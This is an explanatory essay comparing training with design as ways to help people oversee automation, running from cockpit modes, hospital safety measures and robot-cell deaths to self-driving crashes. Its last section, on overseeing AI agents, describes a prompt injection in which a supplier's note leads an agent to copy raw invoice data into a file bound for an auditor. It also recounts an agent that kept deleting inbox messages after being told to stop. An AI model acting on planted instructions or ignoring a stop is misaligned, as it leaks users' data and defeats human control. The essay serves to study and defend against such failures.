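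The A320 would rank highest under the hierarchy, because its pilot has the least to judge. But Wiener thought only time and experience would show whether the Airbus or the Boeing approach was more effective. The pilot of any of these aircraft still has to recognise the windshear and decide to escape, so even the A320's protection is not quite a guard.

How much a better display would help depends on where the operator goes wrong. In the cruise-mode experiment with twenty Boeing 747 pilots, four acted in time, and nine others looked at the name of the wrong mode but did not act in time. If the four also looked at it, 13 pilots saw the name and fewer than a third of them acted in time. A more conspicuous display that made all twenty look, without improving their understanding, would have raised the number who acted from four to about six. Training that helped everyone who looked understand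 what they saw could have raised it to 13. Where most pilots understand the mode but miss the change, a better display would help more than training.

So a display should not automatically rank above training. The hierarchy ranks measures by how dependably they reduce risk, not by whether the operator could manage without them. A low-ranked display can therefore still be indispensable, as when two states would look the same without the display but call for opposite actions.

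Measures higher in the ranking can also go wrong, particularly if they hide something from the operator. ICAO's *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks* (1992) describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled almost upside down and dived. The crew at first thought their instruments were faulty, and regained control at 9,500 feet.

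A fixed guard seldom masks a growing problem in this way. Wiener proposed simplifying a system before automating it, and having any remaining automation alert the crew when it is compensating for something unusual. He contrasted Douglas, which had automated the transfer of fuel between tanks in the MD-11, with Boeing, which preferred to have fewer tanks. Having fewer tanks left the crew less to manage and fewer problems that automation could mask. Boeing's approach is closer to the top of the military standard's order because it removes some opportunities for error instead of adding a device to deal with them.

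### The objection from hospitals

Liberati and colleagues doubt that the hierarchy is much use in healthcare. They studied four hospital teams in England and Scotland that had looked for hazards in their own work and planned 42 measures to deal with them. By NIOSH's ranking, 35 of the measures were administrative. Six were engineering controls, such as prescribing software that required a pharmacist to check a prescription before releasing it. One was a substitution, in which a hospital replaced its assorted devices for preventing blood clots with a standard pump.

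Liberati and colleagues question the ranking rather than the teams' choices. They object that it treats all training alike, although a lecture has little in common with a simulated emergency. For example, pilots who practised with varied engine and rudder failures landed safely far more often than those who repeated predictable drills, yet the hierarchy would rank both courses the same.

Finer categories would answer this objection and still keep the ranking. The US National Patient Safety Foundation's 2015 guidance on incident reviews classes ordinary training as a weak action but simulation training with regular refreshers as an intermediate one. It also classes warnings as weak, which fits the experience with ground-proximity alarms.

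Liberati and colleagues also argue that a measure has to fit the cause of the problem. If staff don't know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may do more good than buying equipment. Liberati and colleagues cite a proposal by the safety specialist Fred Manuele to make the hierarchy one part of a wider decision process. A defender could reply that the hierarchy was only meant to rank measures that address the hazard. That is fair, but with information problems it is easy to choose a measure that doesn't address the cause. For example, a brighter label may not help people who have never heard of the mode it shows, and a lesson is unnecessary for those who just forget to take the original out of the photocopier.

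Their remaining objection is that the ranking leaves out what gets a measure adopted, such as support from managers and respected clinicians. This is true, but strong and weak measures both depend on these factors, and even prescribing software fails if doctors find a way round it.

The study did not compare how well the 42 measures protected patients, so it cannot show that the ranking is wrong for hospitals, but it does show that the categories are blurred. The two researchers who sorted the measures at first disagreed about six of them. The administrative group included a trolley that kept equipment for treating sepsis together, which is a physical change to the workplace. Only three of the 35 administrative measures were training, so treating "administrative" as another word for training greatly exaggerates how much training hospitals order.

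Liberati and colleagues see more promise in using the hierarchy as a list of prompts. They cite work by Alan Card and colleagues, who turned its levels into questions for staff choosing how to control a risk. The staff came up with more, and more varied, options. This is a good use for the ranking because it makes people consider changing the equipment before they settle for a training course.

### Why organisations still choose training

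Hospital incident investigations consistently produce few strong actions. In a systematic review cited by Liberati and colleagues, 78% of the resulting measures were administrative and only 3.3% eliminated a hazard. Peter Hibbert and colleagues examined 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations in Victoria, Australia. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak.

In a 2017 study of investigations at an American hospital, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues counted training separately and found that it was the most common type of solution, at 20%, just ahead of process changes. Several kinds of accident happened again despite repeated investigations. Training is therefore a popular remedy, but many of the others are weak too.

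These figures partly reflect what hospitals control. A ward manager can book a training session for next week but cannot redesign an infusion pump. When an accident exposes a design fault, the people who have to respond are often the device's users, while the stronger measures are up to a manufacturer who may be in another country.

*A Business Case for Human Factors Investment* (Kjær-Hansen, 1999) describes how problems in air traffic control systems reach the users. If the people who specify a system neglect human factors, the designers inherit the resulting problems. Whatever the designers don't solve passes to the builders, and then to human factors experts, who arrive when changes are already expensive. What the experts can't fix goes into the manual, what the manual can't cover goes into training, and the rest falls to support staff and finally to the users. Kjær-Hansen calls this "passing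 the buck" and considers it normal.

Wiener found an example of what happens at the end of this chain. An airline had bought seven DC-9s from another carrier, and a modified door limited them to 215 knots with the wheels down, compared with 270 for the rest of the fleet. Pilots put up unofficial reminders, and in one cockpit somebody had written "CCXV", the Roman numeral for 215, on the instrument panel in inch-high letters. The remedy was ingenious, but it relied on every pilot noticing it and being able to read Roman numerals.

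Standardising the fleet would have been the better solution, but Wiener acknowledges that this is extremely costly. A physical change to a cockpit needs engineering work, approval of the new design and time on the ground for every aircraft. Regulators also approve training programmes, but an airline can change a lesson without reopening the aircraft's certification. Flight Safety Foundation (1991) advised that training "should not be used as a remedy for poor design", but accepted that once an airline has acquired new equipment, its crews have to operate it safely.

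Training also suits an account of an accident that blames the operator. If a hospital sends a nurse on a course after she enters the wrong drug concentration, it implies that she was at fault. Buying a new pump would suggest that something was wrong with the old one, which a manufacturer facing a lawsuit may be reluctant to admit. Abbott's emphasis on well-educated staff after deaths involving its painkiller pump was convenient for the company, though it may well have believed what it said. Wiener complained that airlines' training departments had become a "dumping ground for inadequate design".

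However, organisations tend to prefer whatever is cheapest for them, which isn't always more training. A manufacturer whose customers pay for training may try to keep it short, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

### "The cost is paid only once"

*So what's it doing now?*, a 2012 article by Isaac and Lord for pilots and air traffic controllers, gives in full a saying that people who want better design often quote. According to the saying, considering human factors at the design stage is costly, but "the cost is paid only once", whereas an operator who has to make up for bad design through training pays every day and, worse, nobody can be sure that the trained person will respond correctly "when the chips are down".

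Isaac and Lord set the saying apart from their own text but do not name its author. ICAO made a similar point twenty years earlier, warning in its 1992 guidance that a flaw left uncorrected when equipment is designed or bought "will be paid for, many times over". Wiener helped ICAO produce that guidance and made his remark about the dumping ground a year later. He is therefore a likely source of the idea, but the evidence doesn't establish who coined the saying.

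The same ICAO passage reports no agreement on how far professional pilots could be expected to adapt to a poor design. This gap matters because any manufacturer can claim that a little adaptation is reasonable.

Figures on the cost of late changes support the first half of the saying. EGHD (2022), a paper on human factors in air traffic management, cites an estimate by the European agency EUROCONTROL that a problem costing €1 to correct at the design stage might cost up to €60 during development and up to €100 once the system is in service. The paper also cites a Canadian defence programme that reported savings of 108% during its projects and up to 4,000% over the life of the equipment, though the larger figure is a projection.

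The high price of late changes also explains why a manager might reasonably choose training. Let C be the cost of a redesign, T the yearly cost of training people to cope without it, N the number of years the equipment will remain in use, and r the yearly rate at which the organisation discounts future spending. Redesign is cheaper if

C < T × (1 − (1 + r)^−N) / r.

Suppose the fix would have cost €1 million at the design stage but now costs €100 million, and the training costs €5 million a year for 25 years. At the design stage, the fix would have paid for itself within months. Now the training is the less expensive option, because its total cost of €125 million is equivalent to €53 million today at a discount rate of 8%. The saying is right about the original designer, but a manager who inherits the equipment would save money by choosing the training.

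This comparison leaves out the second half of the saying, that trained people still make the error sometimes. If the remaining accidents cost an average of another €5 million a year, the total rises to €107 million and the redesign is cheaper again. The cost of those accidents is much harder to estimate than the price of a course, so it is easy to leave out of the budget. A manufacturer may also have little reason to redesign unless a customer or regulator insists, because it pays for the work while its customers save on training and their passengers have fewer accidents.

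## How are the findings applied to industrial robots and automated vehicles?

A stationary factory robot may be switched off, paused, stopped by a fault, or waiting for a part to arrive. These states can look identical to someone beside the robot, but unless it is switched off, it can start moving without warning. Clearing a fault can itself set the robot moving. For example, if dust has kept a sensor from registering a part, wiping the sensor may send the signal that starts the robot.

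Robot standards address this danger mainly through design, with training as support. Automated vehicles depend much more on a person to watch the road and take over in time. Training and alerts have so far made people only modestly more reliable at this.

### The death of Regina Elsea

Regina Elsea, who was 20, had worked for about three months as a machine operator at Ajin USA, a car parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. On 18 June 2016 a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of the plant's robot cells, which are gated enclosures where robots weld and move parts. Two supervisors and several other employees went in to find the problem, and Elsea joined them. A robot started up and pinned her against another machine, and she died the next day.

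Judge John Gatto set out the plant's rules for entering a robot cell in the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order* (2023). Anyone going in had to put the robots on hold, switch them to manual mode, open the gate at the back and hang a personal lock on it. Opening the gate deactivated the robots, and the locks kept it from closing. This procedure, known as lockout, protects people whatever state the robot was in beforehand, so they don't need to work out why it has stopped.

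Nobody hung a lock that day. One supervisor testified that he had "assumed that it was locked out". The judge disbelieved other parts of his testimony, so this may have been an excuse, but the assumption is easy to make because a robot waiting for a signal, with several people standing calmly around it, looks just like one that cannot move.

The supervisor also conceded that a single lock would have kept the robot still. If four people each independently remembered their lock 70% of the time, all four would forget only about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But people who see colleagues inside a cell may assume that somebody has already locked the gate, in which case four people are hardly safer than one.

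More lockout training would probably have achieved little. The supervisor knew the rule, and managers had been warning each other since 2014 that employees were ignoring it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that in the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without locking out at least five times while supervisors were present.

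Skipping the lock also saved time. One operator testified that lockout added roughly two minutes to replacing a worn welding tip, and another said she replaced four or five tips a day. Over 250 working days, an operator who never locked out would save more than 35 hours and make about a thousand entries, probably without incident. Like the pilots who mostly see their autopilot level off, such an operator learns from experience to see the precaution as unnecessary. Supervisors could have countered this by enforcing the rule. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation, and its sentence included $1.5 million in fines and restitution, weekly inspections, and an outside auditor.

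Better guarding could have protected Elsea even though nobody followed the rule. Light curtains, which stop a robot when someone breaks a beam, covered the front of the cells, and workers could safely wipe some sensors from there. The sensor Elsea was trying to clear was out of reach from the front, and no light curtain protected it. A scanner that detected anyone inside the cell could have kept the robots stopped. So could a gate that opened only with a key from the control panel, if the robots could not run until the key was returned. Such a gate makes workers take the safe step first, just as some cash machines make customers take their card before the cash. It would not protect a second person who followed the key holder in and stayed after the key holder left.

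The effect of a different restart design is harder to judge because Judge Gatto did not establish what restarted the robot. If it resumed automatically when a sensor cleared, a control system that required a separate start command would have prevented the movement. If somebody at the control panel started it, the system would also have had to detect the people inside the cell. A light showing that the robots were live would have contradicted the supervisor's assumption, but the security video shows employees entering cells without pausing, so they might have walked past it.

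The same decision contains a plainer comparison of training with guarding. Ajin's workers used press welders, which close two electrodes on a metal part when the operator steps on a pedal. Sometimes the machine fed one nut too many. Operators had learned to take the part out before removing the extra nut, but in 2012, 2013 and 2014 three of them reached in and caught their fingers when they pressed the pedal by accident. A supervisor agreed that relying on this practice made employees responsible for not getting hurt. The safety manager asked for money to guard the machines, and the company declined. An operator might press the pedal several thousand times in a shift, so even a well-trained one will occasionally press it at the wrong moment. A two-hand control would have kept the operators' fingers away from the electrodes each time.

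Judge Gatto upheld the citations for the unguarded welders, reasoning that employers cannot rely on employees' behaviour where the rules require a physical guard. The commission later ordered a review of his decision.

### Who has to prevent the restart?

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, divides safety duties between two companies. Part 1 of the 2025 edition covers the robot and applies to its manufacturer, which must provide reliable stopping functions and controls. Part 2 covers the finished cell and applies mainly to the integrator, the company that combines the robot with grippers, conveyors and fences. The division makes sense because a manufacturer cannot know where a customer will put the gate. Both companies must also supply information for users, which the employer needs to train staff and write its lockout procedure.

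The integrator's work would have mattered most at Ajin. Under ISO 10218, people should reset a safeguard from outside the protected space, where they can see that nobody is inside, and the reset alone must not start the robot. Where the layout blocks the view, the integrator needs another way to detect people. ISO 14118, which covers unexpected start-up, prioritizes disconnecting the machine from its energy supply and releasing or containing stored energy such as compressed air. It also covers control measures for work that people cannot do with the power off.

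The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the current directive in January 2027, imposes similar legal duties and ranks design, protective measures and information for users in the same order as ISO 12100. Restarting after a stop generally requires a deliberate action on a control, although a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The person at the control must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is there. The manufacturer may rely on a warning signal only if neither is possible, and the signal must give people time to get out or prevent the start.

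American law gives warnings a bigger role. The US lockout rule applies when a machine could start unexpectedly, and according to a ruling that Judge Gatto quoted, a start is "unexpected" if nothing gives adequate advance notice of it. An employer can therefore argue that the rule doesn't cover a machine with a good enough warning. That argument is reasonable when a worker is standing by an open gate and has ten seconds to leave, but poor when the worker's arm is behind a fixture. The European order, which puts the warning last, suits the second case better.

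### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine is usually, but not always, the cautious choice. An electromagnet drops its load when the power fails, and a vacuum gripper can too. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on.

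An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on what an immediate loss of power would do. Category 1 is often better for a robot swinging a heavy part, because a sudden stop might throw the part. Neither category guarantees that a magnet will keep holding, so the designer may also need a gripper that stays closed without power or a separate power supply for the magnet. The EU regulation requires that a machine not drop or eject what it is holding when power fails. The US lockout rule also requires an "orderly shutdown" that does not add to the danger.

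A category 2 stop avoids these problems but brings back the hidden state. ISO 10218 allows a robot to wait under power beside a person while a safety system checks that it does not move, and to resume when the person has left. This is convenient for someone who loads parts by hand all day. But the waiting robot looks switched off, so a visitor or maintenance worker may treat it that way.

If a robot has pinned someone, an emergency stop prevents it from pressing harder but may also lock its brakes and hold the person there. Restarting the robot could free them or crush them, depending on which way the arm moves first. ISO 10218 therefore requires a way of moving the arm without motor power. Rescuers have to know how to use it, because releasing the wrong brake can let the arm fall. Drills are a good way to teach this, since rescuers won't have time to read the manual.

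Automated vehicles can face the same problem. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi ran into her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the taxi then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled its fleet to change the software. In a factory, a rule that a machine may not move again until somebody has checked around it would prevent this kind of movement.

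### What the Uber test car told its operator

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 miles per hour killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the automated system had registered and what it told the operator:

| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What it told the operator |
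|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first still, then moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the car could steer around | Nothing |
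| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, and an emergency | Nothing |
| 0.2 | The same, with a collision now unavoidable | A sound, as the system began to slow the car gently |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

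When the system detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over if necessary, but the operator received no alert when the delay began. If the braking the system was permitted to use could not prevent a collision after the delay, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact, and Uber relied on the operator to do so.

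The operator was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

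She had plenty of training. Her three-week course taught operators to watch for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and used motorised dummies on a closed track. She had also driven the test route 73 times in automatic mode. Uber told its operators to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and prohibited them from using phones. Yet in the 11 months before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule through occasional checks of in-car video. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. About five months before the crash, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone.

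An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have come too late for a person to stop the car. The NTSB's figures for speed and braking imply that the car was then about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 21 metres to stop at full braking, so a person would have had almost no time to react. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during the delay.

The car's own safety equipment could have prevented the collision. Volvo had fitted a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off while it was driving because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. By the same arithmetic, the operator would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up, understand what was happening and brake, which is possible but tight. Without the operator's help,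 the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in track tests by a British research centre, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

A design change that did not depend on the operator would probably have protected the pedestrian best. An earlier warning might also have protected her, but more of the same training probably would not have. Uber later resolved the radar and braking conflicts, kept Volvo's systems on, and removed the one-second delay. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Because Uber made these changes together and also cut its maximum test speed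 from 45 to 25 miles per hour, its later record cannot show which of them matters most.

### Teaching drivers or watching them

Most people who supervise an automated car are its owners, who have had nothing like a three-week course. They learn mainly by trial and error or from the manual, and few receive instruction from the dealer. *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) notes that features that control speed and steering can turn a driver into a passive monitor while still having important limitations. Training can also help drivers only if they take it. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) aimed to develop training that drivers would use. It measured how far drivers engaged with the training and left the effect on their driving for later research.

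In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) developed an alternative to teaching drivers what the car cannot do. Her course said less about the car's limitations, such as its inability to detect faded lane markings, and more about the driver's responsibility to watch the road and be ready to act. She doubted that teaching the limitations was practical, because drivers would have to learn and remember so many. Her survey of North American drivers also found that, among those with experience of such systems, knowing more about the limitations made no significant difference to how much they trusted the systems or intended to rely on them.

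DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. The 47 participants received training about the automation's limitations, training about the driver's responsibility, or no training. All drove with a system that reminded them to keep their eyes on the road, and all had another task that could distract them. In each of eight events, the car had to slow down to avoid a collision, and clues in the traffic gave drivers a chance to anticipate the event.

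Before any clue appeared, drivers trained in responsibility took fewer long glances of three seconds or more at the other task than either of the other groups. Drivers trained in limitations took over more slowly than the other two groups, including the untrained one. DeGuzman and Donmez do not report that responsibility training made takeovers faster than no training, so its clearest benefit was to attention. Some of its benefits, such as more time spent looking at the clues, appeared only in the kinds of event the course had covered. Training with the spacecraft aid was specific in the same way.

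Perhaps drivers who had learned a list of limitations waited to see whether the situation matched an item on it, whereas drivers who had learned that they were responsible reacted immediately. This is a guess, and with about 16 people in each group, the result needs repeating before courses stop teaching limitations. A driver who doesn't know that the car ignores stationary lorries has no particular reason to look out for them. But if a course is short, teaching drivers that they are responsible seems more useful than teaching them the car's limitations.

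The experiment also shows that monitoring and training can complement each other, since the course had an effect even though every driver received reminders. It cannot show how much the reminders achieved, because nobody drove without them. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* describes a study in which people drove repeatedly in a simulated city with a system that checked where they were looking. The paper suggests that this enforcement may have limited how much drivers' attention to the road changed with experience. If so, monitoring can prevent some of the decline in attention that comes with familiarity. However, the participants were mostly young men, and the study did not compare driving with and without monitoring.

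Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitor. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported that people new to Tesla's Autopilot learned how long they could attend to other things before its reminders escalated. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those reminders. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor that detects a hand on the wheel, but it cannot measure whether the driver has understood the scene. Eye tracking would also have missed the error of the students who opened the right readings and still followed a false diagnosis.

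Takeover displays are meant to help drivers understand the automation by showing what it is doing or how reliable it currently is. Their effect is difficult to assess separately from that of training. For example, *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* had participants read a tutorial on four situations the automation could not handle, including fog and worn road markings, before testing the displays. The experiment therefore tested the displays on drivers who had just had a lesson, and few car owners get one.

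A display can also use touch, as the shaped levers in wartime bombers did. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) asked ten people to watch a cursor and judge which of three moving targets a hidden operator was steering it towards. They were right 88.3% of the time when they rested a hand on a joystick that moved with the operator's, 84.7% when they could only see the joystick move, and 86.6% when they had neither. Only the difference between touch and sight was statistically significant. This suggests that a second thing to look at may distract people, but it does not establish that touch is better than no extra information. Nobody had to intervene, and the joystick followed a human rather than a machine. Still, the result raises a question about Uber's rule that operators hover their hands above the wheel, where they could not feel the system turning it.

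Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues propose a more radical design, which reverses the roles, in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*. They consider people probably inadequate as supervisors of today's driving automation. In their design, the human drives, while an eye tracker monitors for distraction and hands control to the automation only when needed. The driver would not be told that the backup was active, to discourage reliance on it. The design keeps the driver in practice and gives the constant monitoring to a machine, which doesn't get bored. However, the concealment deliberately creates a hidden state, and a driver who looks up and steers while the automation is also steering could experience an automation surprise.

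### Helping driverless cars from a distance

People in control centres assist driverless taxis. At Waymo, the largest American operator, remote staff do not normally steer. When the software is uncertain about a situation, it sends them camera images and a question, and they answer or suggest a route. The software then determines how the car uses the reply. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

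That ratio works only if the cars seldom need help at the same moment. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, 25 workers will be busy. If something makes every car send six requests an hour, the work will occupy 150 people, and a staff of 70 will fall steadily behind. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions while they waited. Better training would have shortened each answer slightly. Waymo chose to change the software so that the cars could proceed more decisively during an outage.

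A remote worker's answer can also make a situation more dangerous. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, and its software prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were on. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the signals were still on. This intervention was unsafe because the car would have been safer without an answer.

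The right remedy depends on why the worker was wrong. If the images showed the signals clearly and the worker misread them, a lesson on school buses might help. If the images were poor or cut off at the wrong moment, the worker needed a better view. A change to the software could help in both cases. Waiting behind a bus delays the car by a few seconds, while passing one could kill a child, so a car that has detected a possible school bus could stay put unless its sensors and the worker both indicate that the way is clear. A worker's error alone could then no longer send the car past a bus, and the worker could still stop the car from making its own mistake. The drawback is that more cars would wait behind parked buses.

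Lawmakers have begun to set requirements for remote supervisors' training and interfaces. Germany has allowed people to drive cars remotely on public roads since December 2025, under rules that include special training for the drivers. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers autonomous mobile machines such as warehouse robots and some farm vehicles, focuses more on the interface. It requires that any remote supervisor of such a machine receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and an alert when a dangerous situation calls for intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, restart it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area where it works. Limiting the commands leaves fewer chances to do harm, but a restart can still endanger somebody the cameras don't show.

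## Do the findings carry over to people overseeing AI systems?

People who oversee AI systems also have to learn what an automated system is doing and decide whether to step in. The earlier findings carry over well when overseers lack facts about the system's actions, such as which files it has read or whether it can restore what it deleted, but less well when they lack facts about an AI model's reasons, because no interface can yet show those reliably.

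### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education or critical infrastructure, must build them so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 4 concerns AI literacy for systems of every risk level, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and recognise the harm it can do.

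The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties for high-risk systems, including the design duty, now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The law firm's summary lists no change to the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The training duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but the amendment weakened it. Organisations now have to support the development of AI literacy instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it.

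Article 14 also calls for providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since students who had been briefed still followed many wrong instructions, and physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still did worse when given flawed advice. A permanent on-screen reminder might satisfy the wording but have no effect, like Skitka's "Verify" prompt.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

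The Act does not define effective oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. They say that training could in principle help with all four. But no course can create a stop button or reveal a fact that the system doesn't show, which suggests a stricter division:

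| Condition | What design has to supply | What training can add |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A stop, override or undo that works | Practice in using it |
| Epistemic access | The facts of the moment, such as what the system is about to do | Knowledge of what those facts mean |
| Self-control | Few enough requests for a person to keep up | Recognising when attention is slipping |
| Fitting intentions | Little | An understanding of what the role requires |

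The last two conditions also depend on the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing an AI agent is usually also its user. That person wants the task finished, and every refusal delays it.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their corrections mattered. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a way of sharing cases with colleagues made it less isolated, but the doubt remained. The lecturer had used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, so their work had little effect for any display to show.

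### What an overseer of a software agent must see

A software agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email, files and a web browser. The person overseeing it may approve a step, interrupt the work or redirect it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has allowed the agent to send files and has approved the auditor as a recipient.

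The file's origin is a hidden state, because a report.csv containing only totals would produce the same prompt. The error bound for indistinguishable states therefore applies to anyone who judges by the prompt alone. Training could teach people to open every attachment before approving it, but they would have to keep doing so even after many harmless files. Approving the request is an unsafe intervention, like the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus, because the agent would otherwise have waited.

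To approve safely, the person therefore needs to see exactly what is pending and what the agent has already done, at least where it affects the present request. Hossain and colleagues recommend that a separate monitor record the actual tool, file and recipient, so the person doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. If any of these changes after the review, the system should check again. Otherwise it can carry out a different action from the one the person approved.

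Third, the interface should show what can be undone, because this matters when deciding whether to stop an agent as well as whether to approve its actions. Suppose an agent is replacing a shop's price list by deleting the old one and uploading a new one. Someone who stops it between the two steps leaves the shop without prices, which is worse than letting it finish. The interface should show that the task is half done and whether the old list can be restored. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that people be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that stop switches and rollbacks may fail with agents that take irreversible actions.

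A stop control also has to work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. She knew what was happening and what to do about it, but she lacked causal power because her instruction was only a request to the model. A control outside the model, such as one that cuts off its access to the inbox, would not have depended on the model's compliance.

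### Whether better prompts help

Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
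| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising them may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest displays.

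Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in the experiment, which changes the trade-off between the two displays. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and people judge requests as they did in the experiment. Over 1,000 requests, people using the display organised around consequences would stop about three more unsafe actions than people using the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and, at the median times, take nearly five more hours.

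Software can make some of these decisions instead and, like a guard on a press, it works even when nobody is paying attention. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as a gate that blocked requests without asking anyone. Across 120 test runs containing attacks, it cut one agent's unsafe actions from 52 to 6, while harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. The agents used small, older models and the tasks were artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over.

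Changing the interface doesn't always help. *Task-State Governance* (2026) compared two interfaces for an agent that operates on-screen programs, and people's interventions succeeded in 12 of 35 scored cases with each. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants felt more in control of an agent whose steps they could inspect and edit one at a time, although that is not evidence that they caught more errors. Redirecting this agent was easier because they could correct a single step, whereas with the ordinary agent they had to rewrite the whole request.

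### Approving by habit

The largest study of approval habits is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covers the company's own coding agent. It reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a decision about the whole task, though they may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach.

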